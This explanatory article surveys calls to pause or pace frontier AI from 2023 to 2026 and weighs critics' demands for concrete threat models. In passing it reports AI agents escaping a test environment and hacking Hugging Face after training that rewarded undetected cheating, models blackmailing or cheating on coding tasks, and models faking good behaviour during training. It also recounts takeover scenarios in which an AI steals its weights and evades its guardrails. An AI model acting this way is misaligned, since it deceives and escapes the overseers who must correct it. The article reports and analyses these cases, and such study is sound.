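# Calls to pause frontier AI and the demand for specified threat models

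## What the calls for a pause ask for, and what a threat model is

Calls to pause frontier AI are public demands that companies or governments halt, or at least slow, the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. "Frontier AI" covers both those systems and the training runs that produce them, which are the weeks or months of computation in which a model acquires its abilities. The demands began in earnest with an open letter in March 2023. By November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, were publishing their own proposals. Critics have objected throughout that the people calling for a halt warn of catastrophe without specifying who or what would cause it, by which steps, and how likely those steps are.

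The critics want a threat model. The term comes from security engineering and means a description of who or what could cause a harm, with which capabilities, by which steps, and against which defences.

### Warnings and threat models

Suppose a neighbour warns a householder that her home is not safe and that somebody will break in sooner or later. The neighbour may well be right, and may have good grounds for saying so, but she can't tell from the warning what to fix, and a year without a burglary would hardly count against it. A threat model would describe how the break-in could happen. For example, a thief with a screwdriver and ten minutes to spare climbs the side gate on a weekday when the house is empty, forces the old latch on the kitchen window, takes the laptop and leaves the way he came, while the alarm covers only the front door. She can check nearly every part of that. She can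 try the latch with a screwdriver, and if it holds, the model is wrong at that step. She can also ask the police how burglars got into other houses in the street, and work out that a better latch will do more for her than a second lock on the front door.

The sequence of gate, window, laptop and escape is a risk pathway. In AI, a risk pathway is the ordered chain of events from a system's capability or behaviour to a harm. A pathway breaks if any one of its steps fails, though a thief who finds the window shut may still try the back door. The choice of actor matters as much as the steps, because if the likely burglar is a former lodger who kept his key, the window latch won't keep him out.

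The two main kinds of actor in AI threat models are people and AI systems themselves. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose using an AI system, such as a criminal group that uses a model to break into a hospital's computers. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against their operators' intentions and that nobody can correct any longer. Refusing dangerous requests and screening customers may stop the criminal group, but these measures do little about a model that pursues aims its developer never gave it.

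A threat model also needs to state the size of the harm. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, though writers set different thresholds for it. An MIT survey of 272 experts, covered in Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue*, set the threshold at one million deaths, $100 billion in losses or harm on the scale of a civilisation. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Existential risks are a very small subset of catastrophic risks, so somebody who cites extinction and then describes an expensive cyberattack still needs to explain how the cyberattack would lead to extinction.

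### The calls from 2023 to 2026

The first large call for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories, who numbered 27,565 by early May, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the halt to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They presented the dangers as questions, asking whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation. These harms are very different, and the letter does not explain how any of them would come about. Readers who want an explanation have to look for one in the twelve works listed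 in a footnote, which include *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

It is also unclear when that pause would have ended. Labs and outside experts were to spend the time working on shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the signatories set the pause's minimum length in months and did not settle whether training could resume if the protocols were unfinished. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, soon asked them pointed questions about their reasoning.

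Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) called for a worldwide and, as Business Insider reported, indefinite moratorium on large training runs. He wanted governments to shut down all the large clusters of specialised chips that train the biggest models, and to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if preventing large training runs required it. He wrote that if development goes on, "everyone will die", but he described only part of how this might happen, with an example in which an AI gets out of the computer by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order. His case rests mainly on the claim, quoted by Futurism, that surviving something much smarter than humans would take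 precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and he saw no sign that people would be much readier in the foreseeable future.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. People often cite the statement alongside the pause letters, but it did not ask for any work to stop. Company heads publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction three years before they were willing to slow down because of it.

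The next call included an explicit condition for lifting the halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI able to outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories wanted the ban to stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. A preamble lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction, again without the steps that would lead to them. This omission also affects the condition for lifting the ban, since scientists can hardly agree that a danger is under control before they agree on what it consists of.

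Until the summer of 2026, most calls for a pause came from campaigners and academics. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman, who said he had felt the breach "viscerally", then began to talk about pacing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When Amodei asked for a slowdown in September, he gave the incident as one of his two reasons. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, as Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations recounted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

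More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure and before their bosses' essays appeared. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the full text with a count of 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 4% of the three companies' combined workforce. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

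The danger described in that letter is that companies automate AI research and capabilities then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. This is the start of a pathway to harm, but the letter doesn't specify the harm itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could cover both models that break out of their enclosures and hack companies, which had just happened, and machines that one day crowd out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous "on purpose", and defended it because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. The signatories did hold different views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy was against stopping. The vagueness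 of a joint letter is therefore poor evidence that its signatories have no threat model, or that they share one.

Amodei (2026), writing alone, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. His second was a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, no better aligned with its operators' wishes but more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

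This scenario comes closer to the burglar with the screwdriver than anything in the earlier letters, because it has an actor, an act, a sum of money and a date. It does not explain how the swarm would get from a few breached companies to the whole internet, which defences it would meet, or how likely any of this is. The botnet's cost alone would make it catastrophic by the MIT survey's threshold, though the harm would fall far short of extinction. Amodei added that the damage would keep growing as AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails, but he did not explain how it would grow.

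He proposed that companies give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to their work, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He hoped slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

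At a conference in New York on 18 November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, returned to the older and larger demand for a pause. Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel* that he called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and use the time to make them more reliable, close the loopholes that let users get round safeguards, and help patch critical infrastructure. Hendrycks said that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years and "a more blunt intervention" was now needed. This may be a good political argument, but it doesn't add a step to any pathway to harm.

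Two more proposals followed on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing more generally. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* gives two of the details: public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or deployment, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had also put off training its next model until at least January.

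Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and a rule that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, together with other tests. They said they feared that something vastly beyond human understanding may be beyond human control even if perfectly aligned. They did not fix the first limit or name anyone to verify compliance, a gap that Diario TI also noted.

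| Call | What is to stop | For how long | Danger named | Steps from AI to harm | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control of civilisation | None; a footnote lists twelve works | Unclear: six months, or finished safety protocols |
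| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Large training runs and large chip clusters, worldwide | Indefinitely | Death of everyone | A fragment: escape from the computer through made-to-order proteins | No condition set |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing | Not applicable | Human extinction | None | Not applicable |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until the conditions hold | A range from economic obsolescence to extinction | None | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
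| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet; asks for the tools to pace development | Not applicable | Capabilities that outrun understanding and control | The opening step only: automated research speeds up progress | Not applicable |
| Amodei, September 2026 | No halt; a slower rate of capability gains | Hopes to gain a year or two | Runaway self-improvement; misaligned swarms of agents | Partial: swarm, botnet, damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | No end point; evaluators confirm that companies take adequate time |
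| Hendrycks, November 2026 | The biggest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models | Indefinitely | Only implied, by the security repairs he wants made | None | No condition set |
| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | Use of a much more capable model to build its successor; any training or deployment that testers block | 60 to 90 days per model for the wait | Cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control | None; lists the choices that raise or lower the risk | The wait runs out |
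| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | Progress past each capability threshold | Until safeguards suffice | Superintelligence beyond human control | None | Proof of safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor models |

### Pausing, slowing down and being able to pause

A pause is a halt to training or deploying systems above some level, for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. A complete proposal specifies both the observation that triggers the halt and what ends it. A slowdown lets training continue but limits how fast capabilities improve. Building the option to pause means preparing the treaties, monitoring and technical checks that a later halt would need, while development continues as before.

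Press coverage often confuses calls for a pause with calls for international coordination to pace AI research. Semafor described industry leaders as joining calls for a pause when they signed "Pacing the Frontier", but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The difference matters when critics ask for a threat model. People can ask for the means to respond to danger without predicting the specific harm, but they have much more to explain if they want an immediate pause across frontier AI.

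Amodei distinguishes pacing from a pause. In September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that the worry about authoritarian states seems to apply to a pause that China does not join, and he wanted Amodei to say whether he would accept one that included every relevant party. He also found no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible.

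In practice, a slowdown can become a pause. A developer that cannot yet show the safeguards OpenAI proposes would have to stop at the threshold, possibly for a long time, and a tester with the power to block training could halt one company while the others carried on. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what observation would convince him of that.

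## The complaint that the danger is never spelled out

People who complain that nobody spells out the danger of AI want at least one of three things. They may want a mechanism, the steps that lead from an AI system to the harm. They may want a model, here a calculation that derives a probability from stated assumptions. Or they may want a test, an observation that would count against the claim.

Answering one of these demands may not answer the others. A novelist can supply a mechanism for almost any disaster, such as the theft of a virus, without knowing how often people steal viruses. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires well without knowing how the next one will start, because they have records of earlier fires. The demands for a mechanism and a model can also conflict. Each step that a writer adds to a story gives critics something more to check, but makes the whole story less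 likely to come true. A single detailed route to catastrophe will therefore nearly always look improbable, and a fair estimate of the risk has to add up many routes, including some that nobody has written down.

### By which steps?

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson put four questions to the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter. He was working at OpenAI that year on the theory of AI safety, but he spoke only for himself. He asked whether the signatories' reasons would also have justified pausing the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet, all of which terrible people were likely to misuse. He asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would ever know that it was safe to resume. He also asked those signatories who had been ridiculing GPT as a "stochastic parrot" until about a week earlier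 how the same system could now threaten everybody's existence.

A signatory can answer the question about the printing press only by naming a mechanism, something AI could do that a press could not, and the question about resuming only by proposing a test. Aaronson conceded that Yudkowsky and those who share his views could answer all four questions. They would say that AI could be to humans what humans are to orangutans, and that six months is much too short but better than nothing. They would allow training to resume once people understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems will do no harm, and they find GPT-4 terrifying because it is so impressive.

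Aaronson wrote that the causal story that begins with training GPT-5 and ends with the death of his two children and all other carbon-based life "still has a few too many gaps" for him to fill in. He could imagine the missing steps, but he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from human stupidity, and he didn't see why the first story should be a thousand or a million times likelier than the second. He was asking for a threat model, and a reader replied under the essay that he had set the bar too high, because a shutdown would already make sense if the two stories were equally likely. The reader is right about the arithmetic, but even odds are also an estimate, and Aaronson had no steps on which to base one.

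People inside the field have made the same complaint. Somebody once asked Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, why so few people had written concrete threat models for existential catastrophe, as he himself had. He guessed at several reasons. Any concrete story is almost certainly wrong, so people write vaguer ones that are more likely to be true. It isn't clear what anybody would do with a detailed story. Readers with the right background will spot a mistake in it, and others may then hold the mistake against the whole view, which is demoralising. The work is slow and hard. Many of the people most interested in forecasting expect AI to improve so fast that they feel there is little left to describe.

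These are mostly reasons why people avoid spelling out the danger, so the shortage of written routes is weak evidence that no routes exist. But they also give some reason for suspicion, because if a story is too vague for anyone to find a mistake in it, the fact that nobody has refuted it doesn't show much.

Writers who do describe the whole scenario tend to rush the ending. In AI 2027, a widely read scenario, an AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray once nearly everyone is infected, and sends drones after the survivors. In other scenarios, humanity dies from mirror-image microbes, or because machines run their own economy until the farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out. These writers seem to care more about how AI becomes superintelligent than about whether the final step would work.

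A popular definition of intelligence helps to hide this gap. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent with no laboratory, money or hands achieves fewer goals. If intelligence includes success in the physical world, calling a system "superintelligent" assumes that it has overcome such obstacles without explaining how.

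The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related point in an open letter in October 2026, which Alexander quoted and answered in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that his argument needs nothing more complicated. That may be enough to show that AI will overtake people, but Pinker's remark about experiments concerns what AI could do after that. Experiments take time, equipment and often other people's help, however clever the experimenter is.

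### From which assumptions, and with what probability?

In the spring of 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, challenged people to name the leading attempt at a canonical paper on the risk from artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. He wanted a paper published in a leading peer-reviewed science journal, with a formal model, or at least some calibration, that indicated a fairly high risk. *Where's the foom?*, a forum post named after the slang for sudden runaway self-improvement, lists the three papers people offered him.

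None of them was what he had asked for. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, puts a probability on each step of an argument, but the numbers are Carlsmith's own judgements. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explains how training might give a system aims its developers did not intend, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* sets out a research agenda. Neither calculates how large the risk is.

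The post's writer had also been looking for something like the risk assessments physicists have made. In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and later physicists asked whether the Large Hadron Collider could produce dangerous black holes. The writer found no equivalent for AI and complained that people had spent a great deal of time on solving the alignment problem and very little on describing it. One simple model could be more useful to governments, lawyers and insurers than ten more blog posts.

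Readers replied that the physicists could calculate from established physics, while nobody has a general science of intelligence that would predict what a new kind of mind would do. A system that rewrites itself, they said, may also soon stop resembling the design that somebody analysed. Much of the risk may come from careless laboratories, theft or government pressure, which no one can model with equations. Formal work can also mislead, as it did when the designers of the hydrogen bomb wrongly calculated that one isotope of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. The writer answered that the people at Los Alamos had modelled one crucial step, not the bomb's effects on society, and that people who worry about AI could do the same.

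That answer seems right to the extent that such a step exists, and the return on self-improvement is a good candidate. Many accounts of catastrophe depend on an AI that improves itself, improves faster as a result, and ends up stronger than everyone else combined. But self-improvement can reach a limit. A compiler, which turns written code into a form a computer can run, can recompile itself to run faster, but repeating this soon stops producing useful gains. In the computer game Factorio, mines yield the material for more mines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore.

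Suppose that a system's ability, C, improves at a rate proportional to C raised to some power p. A model of this step would have to settle the value of p. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as C rises. If p equals 1, the percentage rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises without limit until something outside the formula stops it. Two people who disagree about whether AI will "take off" may be assuming different values of p, and evidence about how much progress each round of research effort produces could bring them closer together.

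One person who took up Cowen's challenge offered $300 for an explicit model of this relationship. Another built a small simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once they are better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The person who built it called it too simple to be strong evidence and reported that Cowen agreed.

Cowen also made this demand of Dan Hendrycks, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. Hendrycks, who in November 2026 would call for an indefinite pause, had argued in a paper that natural selection would probably favour AI systems over people, and had given a probability of doom above 80%. Cowen couldn't see why the paper should lead anyone to such an extreme figure. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked for one here. He wanted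 it to include two assumptions. The first was that people will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, so selection will favour those systems, at least early on. The second was that people can offer AI systems incentives, as employers do with staff whose work they can't constantly watch. In economists' models of such contracts, an employer can get the best possible result from a worker who is indifferent to risk, while a risk-averse worker shirks somewhat but still gets a fair amount done.

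Both assumptions could lower Hendrycks's figure, and it is reasonable to ask by how much, but they don't refute his argument. Cowen limited them to the early stages, and people who choose the systems that please them may choose ones that only appear to serve them. A model would at least show where the two men start to disagree, perhaps at a certain level of ability or once people can no longer tell good work from bad. Cowen's position is also incomplete, since he offered no model in which the risk was low, and Scott Alexander accused him of treating uncertainty as if it were safety.

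### What would count against it?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, made the fullest demand for a test in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Their company works on automating jobs with AI, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. They disputed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by present methods will acquire alien preferences and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

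Their main objection is that the book offers parables instead of evidence. They argued that a theory about how training shapes AI should predict something about systems that people have already trained. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, they said, it is unfalsifiable in practice. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence.

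Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing models in an online appendix. Their examples include Claude Opus 4 committing blackmail, several models choosing to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answered that such behaviour is rare and distinctly human, since Hitler was himself human. This is their weakest argument. A model that has learned from human writing will do few things that no human has done, so a theory of "human drives" fits nearly any misbehaviour and is about as hard to refute as the theory it replaces. Danger also doesn't require alien motives. One reader of the essay remarked that a person who became superintelligent would also carry a high risk of disaster, probably through ordinary selfishness.

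Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of its aims, because its developers trained it until it said friendly things. Barnett and colleagues replied that one could dismiss anybody's kindness in this way. In their example, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the poison seriously without specific evidence. The comparison relies on long experience of colleagues, very few of whom are poisoners, and nobody has such experience of superintelligent machines.

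Even so, probability theory partly supports them. If bad behaviour would raise someone's estimate of the danger, its absence must lower that estimate, at least a little. A theorist can say that the change should be small, but he can't say that it should be zero and still count the bad behaviour as evidence. Barnett and colleagues think that Yudkowsky and Soares have broken this rule for years. They say the two men failed to foresee that language models as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with this all along.

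Barnett and colleagues next attack the book's comparison between training and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can predict what an AI will want, just as nobody could have predicted that evolution would give people a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts all the internal numbers that determine a network's output. They think this is closer to how a person learns. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely condemn it too, so they conclude that "you do get what you train for".

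Developers sometimes train for something they never intended, so the claim that they get what they train for is less reassuring than its proponents suppose, though it does at least yield a prediction. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal traced the tactics of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face to earlier training that had rewarded undetected cheating.

Barnett and colleagues also see no reason to expect a sharp line between AIs that people can control and AIs that are able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers must solve alignment before AI crosses that line, because they won't get a second try. Barnett and colleagues point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They argue that AI systems will likewise spend some time able to resist control in some circumstances and not in others, and that people can use that time to find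 and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But they named no failure of this gradual approach that would change their minds, and they too should specify one.

When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. A person can devise a strategy for a model to fake good behaviour during training and drop it later. If today's models are too weak to carry out that strategy, we can't infer from their good behaviour what stronger ones will do.

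The logic is sound, but if weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones, the incidents in Yudkowsky and Soares's appendix also lose some of their force. People who make this reply still have to say which parts of their claim can be checked, and several seem to be checkable. To deceive its trainers, a model needs abilities that researchers can measure separately, such as telling a test from real use or keeping a plan hidden over many steps. Researchers can see whether models with more of these abilities misbehave more or less often, and whether a safeguard that works on one model still works on the next. The person making the claim can also state in advance how capable a model must be before the trouble should begin. If models pass that level and still behave well, the claim is weaker, though by less than one would like, because a model that recognises tests could be behaving well only because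 it knows it is being tested.

A more extreme version of the claim is that the failure will first appear in a system that people can no longer correct. That leaves almost nothing to test beforehand except the reasoning. The claim could still be true, but its supporters are asking everyone else to act on an argument alone.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

The researcher Jacob Coxon posted on X about why he had left Anthropic. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, a sceptical essay by Marx, dates the post to 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

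Coxon had also worked at OpenAI for more than two years, so he was well placed to report what people at both companies believe. His evidence that those beliefs are true is much weaker, and he came close to admitting this. According to *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, he wrote that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

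Hubinger's figure circulated without any stated assumptions, and newspapers soon garbled it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined his percentage with Coxon's date, which fits the same probability into less than half the period. If Hubinger had published even a crude model, with the chance rising each year as capabilities grew, readers could have seen that the two claims differed.

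Journalists tried to explain how the danger would unfold themselves. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" and divided the possibilities into people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. In The Nation, Klare's *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026) promised to map the pathways to extinction. The Associated Press listed nuclear war, engineered germs, a runaway AI for which humans are an obstacle, and the takeover of the internet that Amodei had described. These accounts mostly list weapons and outcomes, and in the Associated Press's account of engineered germs, people carry out the attack.

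The more specific accounts were easier to argue with. Some experts told the Associated Press that bots could hardly overrun the whole internet because it is so divided, an objection to one step in Amodei's scenario. Axios usefully listed five things, each of which researchers can test for, that AI would still have to get much better at before people could lose control of it: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down.

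Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, was willing to suppose that machines wanted to take over the world, were superintelligent and could not be unplugged (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Even then, he wrote, someone would have to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to the complete annihilation of the human species, and he had never seen anyone do so with sophistication. He considered Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but found its account of the extinction itself weak. He also thought that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know very little about war. Yet Aaronson had listed Marcus among the signatories of the 2023 letter, so one can want development to pause and still think that nobody has shown how AI would kill everyone.

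Other critics objected to the probability estimates. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* called the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" and dismissed the percentages as guesswork made to look like mathematics, while accepting that the fears behind them were sincere. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in her book on prediction that nine forecasters had put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while a group of 89 superforecasters and other experts had put extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. She concluded from the gap that "we are clueless". The two questions covered different events and dates, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. And if forecasters are clueless, their low figures deserve no more trust than their high ones, so Véliz needs a separate argument for her guess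 that the superforecasters are closer to the truth.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, also asked for a threat model, or at least for evidence that could go into one. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, summarising an article in WIRED, reported her view that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers call for rigorous assessment. She warned that if AI models come to run nuclear systems, their unreliability could cause catastrophic failures. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, had reached a compatible view of nuclear weapons the year before. They thought that strict command-and-control safeguards prevented AI from causing the weapons' use at the time, but that this could change if AI became part of the decision chain. Khlaaf gave no probability either, but she described a condition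 that inspectors could look for and governments could forbid.

The demand for a test came from Michael Vermeer of RAND. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he called forecasts of extinction "prophecies" because every one rests on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would unfold. His own work suggests that investigators can still study the obstacles to extinction without waiting for the outcome. He and colleagues at RAND had examined nuclear weapons, engineered germs and deliberate interference with the climate as possible routes to extinction. They concluded that people would have to take part in each and would meet serious obstacles even then, though they did not rule extinction out.

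Philip Ball, a science writer, made none of the three demands. In Prospect he wrote that the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities. He was dismayed that so few journalists had asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and he objected that the industry had been allowed to decide who counts as an expert. He thinks talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already visible, such as lost jobs, stolen intellectual property and the growing power of a few companies. A complete threat model wouldn't answer him, because he is disputing which dangers deserve attention first. But his point about expertise is relevant to the demand for a mechanism, because most routes to mass death involve fields like epidemics or nuclear command, and someone who trains language models for a living has no special knowledge of these.

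The two writers in the Breakthrough Journal had spent their careers examining predictions of environmental collapse, and they wanted to see both the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind the numbers. They applied this standard to RAND's work, which had ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few warheads exist, but had found it plausible that AI could secretly make potent greenhouse gases on an enormous scale. They asked why an AI that could secretly commandeer that much industry could not use it to build more warheads.

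They also rejected extinction as the standard for judging whether AI is safe. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not count as extinction under RAND's test, but it would still be among the worst events in history. Marcus's demand for the steps to complete annihilation is fair when applied to Coxon and Hubinger, because they predicted it. Someone who wants a pause because they fear a smaller catastrophe has fewer steps to explain.

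## The reply that a danger can be known without its route

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for steps with an example from chess. Anyone who plays Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, can be sure of losing, even though she can't say which piece she will lose first or where the program will trap her king. If she could foresee its moves, she would play as well as it does. They argue that humanity would be in the same position against a superintelligence.

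Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Ability: somebody will build an AI that plans, invents and does science far better than any human.
2. Goals: if they build it with anything like present methods, it will have goals of its own that leave no place for humans.
3. Means: it will have, or be able to get, the means to act on those goals before anybody can stop it.
4. Therefore it will win any conflict with humans, and everyone will die, whichever route it takes.

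Kraus (2025) sets out the reasons behind each premise in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare. On ability, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies openly plan to build such a system, that AI may speed up AI research, and that no physical law keeps silicon below the level of the brain. On goals, they use "want" in a thin sense. The chess program Stockfish behaves as though it wants to win, since it defends its pieces and lays traps, whether or not it feels anything. They think that training for success produces this kind of wanting in any capable system. Engineers can't read a model's aims off the billions of numbers inside it, so they may well end up with a model whose aims they did not choose. On means, they compare the fight to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army. A machine could think thousands of times faster than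 a person, copy itself within minutes and use science that people have yet to discover.

### Why a detailed story can mislead

Someone who accepts this argument has reason to be wary of detailed scenarios. Suppose a takeover scenario has eight steps, each with an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked. The whole scenario then has about a 17% chance of happening. Adding a ninth such step to satisfy a critic who wants more detail lowers that chance to about 13% without making anyone safer.

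A critic who shows that one step would fail has not ruled out the danger, because other routes may remain. A chess player who finds an answer to one of Stockfish's attacks will still face another. Twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance of succeeding, would give about a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. But the routes probably aren't independent, because good monitoring, or an AI with no wish to harm anyone, would close many of them at once. If all twenty succeeded or failed together, the chance of disaster would be 5%.

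Yudkowsky and Soares still tell a story to make the threat more concrete. Three chapters follow an AI called Sable, which evades its safety guardrails, steals its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It then gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it becomes superintelligent, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants. A proof that such factories are impossible would rule out one of Sable's last steps, but not the pandemic, which comes earlier.

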